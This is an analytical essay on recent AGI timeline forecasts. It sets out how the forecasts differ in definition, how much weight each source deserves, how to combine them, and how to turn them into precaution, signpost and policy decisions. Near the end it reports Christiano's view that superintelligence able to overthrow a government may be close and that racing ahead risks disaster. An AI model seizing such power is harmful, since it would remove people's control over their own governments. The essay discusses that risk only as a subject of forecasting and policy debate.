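The next table lists recent forecasts with the exact event each one dates. Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil gave theirs in a debate that Patel summarised on 27 November in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Patel's own forecast comes from an essay two weeks earlier, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). Hassabis's forecast comes from an October profile in the Wall Street Journal, as relayed in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026). Legg's odds come from Digg's *Shane Legg gives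 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026), and his definitions come from an earlier interview covered in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. The expert panel, LEAP, answered in April and May.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
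| Kokotajlo | An intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Even chance by 2040 |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly in 2027 |
| Hassabis | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | In two to three years, so late 2028 to late 2029 |
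| Legg | "Minimal AGI", which can do the mental tasks most people can do | Over 50% before 2028, provisionally 65% |
| Legg | "Full AGI", which also covers exceptional feats such as new scientific theories | Three to six years after minimal AGI |
| LEAP experts | Most of the panel agrees that affordable commercial AI outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work | 80% before 2100; if so, even chance by 2050 |
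| LEAP superforecasters | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, even chance by 2047 |

None of these events involves physical work, except perhaps Erdil's "full automation", so labeling all ten rows "AGI" would mislead anyone interested in factories.

### What disagreement is left

Comparing forecasts that use the same definition of AGI removes some disagreements. Legg and Hassabis are both directors of the DeepMind Institute, a forum for essays on AGI, which defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. Legg's minimal AGI falls short of that definition, so his odds for 2028 don't conflict with Hassabis's later dates. Legg's full AGI matches it better. If minimal AGI arrived at the end of 2027, full AGI would follow between the end of 2030 and the end of 2033, one to five years after Hassabis expects AGI. Legg may have shortened his estimate of the time between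 minimal and full AGI since the interview.

Matching the definitions widens the disagreement between the expert panel and the AI Futures Project. An AI that beats top experts at virtually everything would easily meet the panel's lower standard of ability. Apart from delays in releasing the AI and getting panellists to agree, the panel's event should therefore be more likely by any given date than the project's, yet the panel gives it a far lower chance than the project gives the harder one.

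The Forecasting Research Institute published no figure for the 2020s, but we can estimate one roughly from the experts' overall chance of 20% by 2039. If that chance is spread evenly over the years until 2039, the chance before 2029 is about 4%. If it starts near zero and rises, the figure is closer to 1%. So for similar events and the same deadline, Kokotajlo gives more than 50%, Erdil gives 20%, and the experts' forecast implies a few per cent at most.

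Some of this gap may exist because the panel answered before AI solved two of the prize problems and before METR's report on Anthropic. But the panel changes its mind slowly. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rating of AI's likely impact by 2040 rose only from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale. If surveyed today, the panel would probably still give an answer much closer to its old one than to Kokotajlo's.

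According to Patel, Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed that their probabilities were not hugely different. In odds, Kokotajlo's 50% is one to one and Erdil's 20% is one to four, so a single piece of evidence four times as likely if Kokotajlo is right as if he is wrong would bring Erdil to an even chance. They are close enough to agree that governments need a plan, but they differ much more on what a factory owner should expect in the 2030s, because Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027 and Erdil's median for full automation is 2040.

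### What the field lacks

Sarma and colleagues conclude that AGI forecasting has almost none of the checks that weather forecasting has, where forecasters learn the next day whether they were right and rival groups check each other's models. Nobody has a track record of predicting when AGI will arrive, because it hasn't arrived by any widely accepted definition. Outsiders can't continuously track what AI can do inside companies. Few researchers independently test the influential models. For example, in 2020 Cotra compared the computing power needed for AGI with that of the human brain and got a median arrival date of about 2050. Modest changes to the inputs move that date by decades, yet nobody had systematically replicated the model. It was a blogger who examined the *AI 2027* code and found real errors.

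The tests that forecasters rely on also lose their value quickly, because companies train for them and test questions leak into training data. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's development and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned both facts only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. Sarma and colleagues nevertheless recommended FrontierMath as a test that should stay difficult far longer than most. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the best score had reached 94% by September 2026, about half a year after the RAND review went to press.

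Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing power and investment as robust signals, and specific dates and economic forecasts as weak ones. They also rate the general shift towards earlier dates highly, because surveys, prediction markets and models have all moved in that direction. On the forecasting site Metaculus, for instance, the median forecast for a fairly easy version of AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026.

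That last rating seems too generous. Survey respondents, traders and modellers all react to the same product releases, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked independently. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and may share errors. Their own review has ties to this network. Kokotajlo, Cotra and the sceptic Narayanan all gave feedback on it, and the researchers used language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for most of the drafting. They checked the citations and noticed no consistent slant in the models' mistakes.

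Outsiders have begun to get the kind of access the review asks for. METR had it for eleven weeks at Anthropic, though readers still can't see most of the evidence.

### How much weight a source deserves

Forecasters have no track record on AGI itself, so the nearest substitute is their record on similar questions. Todd compared several groups' expectations with the 18 months of progress up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were the only group that was mostly too optimistic, though not by much, since what they said would happen in six months tended to happen in six to eighteen. The researchers' worst miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median date for AI solving a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty was about 2054.

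A reader could apply the same correction to Hassabis's forecast of two to three years by multiplying it by one to three, which gives two to nine years, or late 2028 to late 2035. The correction worked for six-month statements and may not suit longer ones, but it gives some idea of how wide the range should be.

This record counts in favour of people who expected fast progress, but only on the questions it covers. Most forecasters, including Todd, also correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now. Company leaders' forecasts about driverless cars were poor. The same person's forecasts can therefore deserve a lot of weight on next year's test scores but little on robots. Todd's comparison itself deserves somewhat less weight because it includes Todd's own forecasts and revisits an article in which Todd argued that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility.

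Sources with access to private evidence should also get more weight, within limits. Hassabis and Legg know what their company's unreleased models can do, which helps them predict its next release but helps much less in predicting how quickly builders can finish a power station. Readers can't check private evidence, so it should count for less when the person who holds it could gain by exaggerating.

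Huang could gain because Nvidia sells the chips, and Brockman was promoting a new model. Campaigners have different interests. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause in the same post that puts the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and the early date makes their appeal more urgent. That is a reason to check their reasoning carefully, but not to assume that the campaign produced the date, since people who expect superintelligence next year would have good reason to campaign.

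A forecaster who publicly gives up a well-known position has usually seen something persuasive. Patel had argued for a year and a half that AI's weak ability to learn on the job made it less productive than it looked. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he still rejects the idea that GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work, but he now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. His revised forecast is therefore better evidence than another early date from someone who has always given early dates.

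It isn't independent evidence, however. Patel relies on METR's assessment of Anthropic, which was also the biggest single influence on the AI Futures Project's November forecast. He also thanks Thomas Larsen, one of the co-authors of *AI 2027*, for working with him on much of the essay. If n forecasts are equally uncertain and their errors have a correlation of r, their average is only as accurate as the average of

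n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent forecasts. Four forecasts with a correlation of 0.8 are worth 4 / 3.4, or about 1.2 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2 they are worth 2.5. Nobody has measured the correlation between these particular forecasters, but the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo and Patel together should probably count as little more than one source. If METR's estimate is too high, all three are likely to be too early.

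### Combining the forecasts

The simplest way to combine forecasts is to choose weights that add up to 1, multiply each probability by its weight, and add the results. In a hypothetical example, the probability that AI can do nearly all remote work by the end of 2030 is 80% according to a scenario model, 5% according to an expert panel, and 35% according to independent forecasters.

| Source | Probability | Cautious weights | Contribution | Bold weights | Contribution |
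|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario model | 80% | 0.3 | 24 points | 0.5 | 40 points |
| Expert panel | 5% | 0.4 | 2 points | 0.2 | 1 point |
| Independent forecasters | 35% | 0.3 | 10.5 points | 0.3 | 10.5 points |
| Combined | | 1 | 36.5% | 1 | 51.5% |

The inputs are invented, but they resemble real views. The rough method used above for the LEAP experts gives a probability of 3% to 7% by the end of 2030. Someone who shares Erdil's estimate of 20% before 2029 might reasonably estimate 35% by the end of 2030.

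Moving a fifth of the weight from the panel to the scenario model raises the combined probability by 15 percentage points. Most of that probability comes from the scenario model even when it has the smaller weight, so a reader with limited time should check the model's 80% estimate first. If that estimate should be 60%, the cautious answer falls to 30.5%. Lowering the panel's estimate from 5% to 3% would change the combined probability by less than one point.

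The result also depends on the averaging method. Some forecasters prefer to average the logarithms of the odds, which gives extreme probabilities more influence. With the same inputs, this method produces 28% and 48%. It makes more sense when each source holds a different part of the evidence, while a plain average makes more sense when one source is probably right about how AI works and the others are mistaken. Here the sources disagree mainly about how AI works, so the plain average seems the better choice, but the eight-point difference between the methods is too large for decimal places to be meaningful.

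The combined figure of 36.5%, which nobody in the example believes, reflects the uncertainty of a reader who thinks AI will probably do remote work either quite soon or much later but doesn't know which. A plan made for a date in the middle might not suit either case.

### From remote work to robots

Suppose there is a 25% chance that, once AI can do nearly all remote work, robot production takes off within three years. "Takes off" needs a definition, such as yearly production at least doubling two years in a row. The chance that AI reaches the milestone by 2030 *and* robots follow by the end of 2033 is then

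0.365 × 0.25 ≈ 9%, or 0.515 × 0.25 ≈ 13%.

This slightly understates the chance of a robot takeoff by 2033, because AI might reach the milestone in 2031 and robots might follow quickly, or robot production might take off without the milestone.

The physical claim deserves less confidence than these single figures suggest, because the 25% has much weaker support than anything in the first calculation. The economic models of an industrial explosion don't estimate the probability that companies will build the robots in time. Robot forecasts have a poor record, and forecast errors grow the further ahead people look. Erdil expects AI in 2027 to control robots that do simple jobs such as folding laundry at roughly human speed, which is much easier than building a factory. A reasonable person could put the chance at 5% or at 50%.

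| Chance that AI can do nearly all remote work by 2030 | Robots follow: 5% | Robots follow: 25% | Robots follow: 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36.5% | 2% | 9% | 18% |
| 51.5% | 3% | 13% | 26% |

Changing the weights multiplies the result by 1.4, while moving from the left column to the right multiplies it by ten. For anyone planning a factory, a better estimate of the second step would be more useful than a better estimate of when AI will automate mental work, which forecasters have argued about for years.

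### When the disputed weights matter

If a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L from an event, it is worth its cost on average when the event's probability is greater than C / L. For a loss of 10, a precaution that costs 1 is worth taking when the probability is above 10%, and one that costs 4.5 is worth taking above 45%.

| Cost of precaution | Pays above | Average gain at 36.5% | Average gain at 51.5% |
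|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2.65 | 4.15 |
| 4.5 | 45% | −0.85 | 0.65 |

The cheap precaution is worth its cost with either set of weights, so two managers who disagree about the scenario model can both approve it. A manager would have to put about nine tenths of the weight on the expert panel to reject it. The expensive precaution is worth its cost with one set of weights but loses money with the other, so for that decision it is worth spending time on which forecast deserves more trust.

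The probabilities of a loss that happens only if robot production takes off are 9% and 13%, and at those odds it is unclear whether even the cheap precaution is worth its cost. A college might therefore be right to prepare now for changes in office work but leave its courses for electricians unchanged.

The rule needs some adjustments. If a precaution would prevent only half the loss, its threshold doubles, to 20% for the cheap one. If the loss would bankrupt the company, the company should act at a lower probability than the averages imply. The rule can also mislead when L is enormous and uncertain, because almost any precaution then seems worth its cost. Sarma and colleagues make this objection to arguments for spending heavily to prevent unlikely catastrophes. One remedy is to compare precautions and fund those that prevent the most loss for their cost.

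### Reversible steps

A company can often pay a little to keep the expensive precaution available, rather than taking it now or doing nothing. It might lease part of a site instead of buying it, or order one production line with an option on another.

Suppose the chance of the event is 36%, and next year's evidence will raise it to 75% (which has a 40% chance of happening) or lower it to 10%. Taking the precaution now costs 4.5 and prevents an average loss of 3.6, so the company loses 0.9. Keeping the choice open for a year costs 0.5. If the evidence then points to 75%, the precaution gains 7.5 − 4.5 = 3, and if it points to 10%, the company doesn't buy it. The average gain is

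0.4 × 3 − 0.5 = 0.7.

A precaution that isn't worth buying today can therefore be worth keeping available, but this assumes it will work just as well in a year. If starting late means it prevents a loss of only 7 instead of 10, the average result falls to −0.2 and the option isn't worth buying. People who expect AI to automate research in 2027 worry that evidence clear enough to convince everyone might come too late to act on.

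### Signposts and reviews

Signposts are observable events, named in advance, that would help show which forecast is right. A good signpost is much more likely to appear if one forecast is right than if another is. Suppose a signpost has a 60% chance of appearing next year if AI will be able to do nearly all remote work by 2030, and a 20% chance if it won't. Seeing the signpost would raise a starting probability of 36.5% to 63%, and not seeing it that year would lower the probability to 22%. An event that is equally likely either way, such as another record score on a test that companies train their AI for, should leave the forecast unchanged.

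| Question | Signpost | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Can AI carry out long projects alone? | It completes software projects that would take a person several weeks | The best public model reaches 27 hours, with an even chance of success |
| Is AI taking over AI research? | AI does more than half of the research at a leading company | Anthropic's progress is about twice as fast as before, but outsiders can't check how much of this is due to AI |
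| Does ability lead to output? | National productivity figures show a clear effect | No large effect on GDP or employment |
| Can robots do varied work? | Robots fold laundry at roughly human speed | Erdil expects this in 2027 |
| Is robot production taking off? | Yearly installations of industrial robots double within two years | 542,000 in 2024, and flat since 2021 |

The signposts for long projects, AI research and productivity come from Sarma and colleagues, who list none for robots. They suggest that planners who assume long timelines should reconsider that assumption if AI completes projects of several weeks. If that means 80 hours of work with a 50% success rate, public models would reach it in about May 2027 at the recent pace, or October 2027 at the slower pace since 2019. Anyone planning to use this signpost should decide soon how they will respond when it appears.

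Sarma and colleagues advise against committing to a fixed response when a signpost appears. AI has already passed professional examinations and many tests that were expected to stay difficult for years, and no single result changed policy much. People also dispute what the results mean. For example, AGI Society reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a test of learning in unfamiliar environments under the standard setup, and 99.9% under one that preserved its reasoning between steps. A company can instead commit in advance to holding a review when a signpost appears, and decide how to respond then.

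Reviews should also happen on fixed dates. News about AI mostly covers things that happened, and another year of flat robot installations rarely makes headlines, so people who reconsider only after exciting news will drift towards early dates. The AI Futures Project planned to revise its forecasts every quarter, but partly because the team was finishing *AI 2040*, the second update of 2026 didn't come out until mid-August. In it, Lifland and colleagues wrote that they felt "somewhat more confident". Less than three months later, they made their largest revision of the year. The time between reviews should depend on how quickly the reader can act. A yearly review is enough for a college that changes its courses once a year, but too slow for a government office that watches for dangerous AI capabilities.

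### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A technology forecast can affect the technology it predicts. Moore's law began in the 1960s as an observation that the number of components on a chip kept doubling. Chip companies then used it to plan their research, since any firm that fell behind the curve would lose to its competitors. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy" (quoted by Sarma and colleagues). Forecasts that AGI will arrive soon may work the same way, by attracting investment that buys chips and brings AGI closer. Heavy spending by AI companies is therefore only partly independent evidence for their leaders' forecasts.

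Forecasts can also delay what they predict by frightening people into slowing down, as people who publish early dates hope they will. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off its next model's pretraining (the first large stage of training) by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision, so the company was apparently acting on what it expected to happen.

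The effect on the dates looks tiny. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6% of its length. This is probably partly because Anthropic's smaller experiments and its competitors' work continue. The group wants much stronger measures, so it has some interest in finding this one inadequate, but even an estimate five times as large would be only about two weeks, which is too short to require changing a forecast for 2028.

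A slowdown by the whole industry would be different. Legg has called an earlier proposal by Amodei to slow the release of new models "worth considering", according to Constantin, so other companies may follow. Forecasts that assume no deliberate slowdown, such as the AI Futures Project's in November, need a correction before anyone uses them to plan. If an event has a 50% chance without a slowdown and 20% with one, and a slowdown has a 25% chance, the overall probability is

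0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 20% = 42.5%.

A forecast is also more useful to a government if it includes both conditional probabilities, because the difference between them shows what a slowdown would achieve. Sarma and colleagues think officials have neglected forecasts partly because most give a single probability without identifying which decisions would change it.

### Early dates or any date

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, makes a strong case for acting on early dates. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano puts the chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government at one in three within a year if nobody slows down. Christiano thinks that pressing ahead as fast as possible has a 50% chance of ending in disaster, and that companies should pause work on better algorithms until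 their security and alignment are ready. A reader who cuts his one-in-three estimate to a third still has a probability of about 11%, which is high enough to justify a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss. Few losses are larger or harder to reverse than this one, and waiting for better evidence could leave too little time to act.

But a pause would have much bigger downsides than most precautions. It would delay any benefits from the next models, and it might require an agreement with China. Sarma and colleagues add that hasty rules can protect large companies from smaller competitors and discourage research, and that nobody can count the inventions that people never attempted. Two people who both accept Christiano's probabilities could disagree about a pause because they estimate these downsides differently, and more forecasting won't settle that disagreement.

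Sarma and colleagues prefer policies that are useful on any timeline, such as hiring technical experts, building the capacity to test AI and holding regular talks with other governments. They match the timing of other policies to the evidence. Security measures should respond to what AI can do in the laboratory and assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because a model can be dangerous before it is sold. Help for workers can wait for measurable changes in jobs and wages, but the systems for delivering it, such as better unemployment insurance and retraining programmes, have to be in place beforehand because the legislation can take years.

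These policies depend on timelines more than they seem to. Sarma and colleagues concede that if the shortest timelines are right, many of the preparations they recommend won't be ready in time. A training programme for government experts that produces its first graduates in 2030 is a good investment if Erdil's median is right, but nearly useless if Kokotajlo is right. Governments should therefore start with whatever works soonest. A small team that tests new models could begin within months and would still be useful in 2045, so it should come before the training programme under either forecast.
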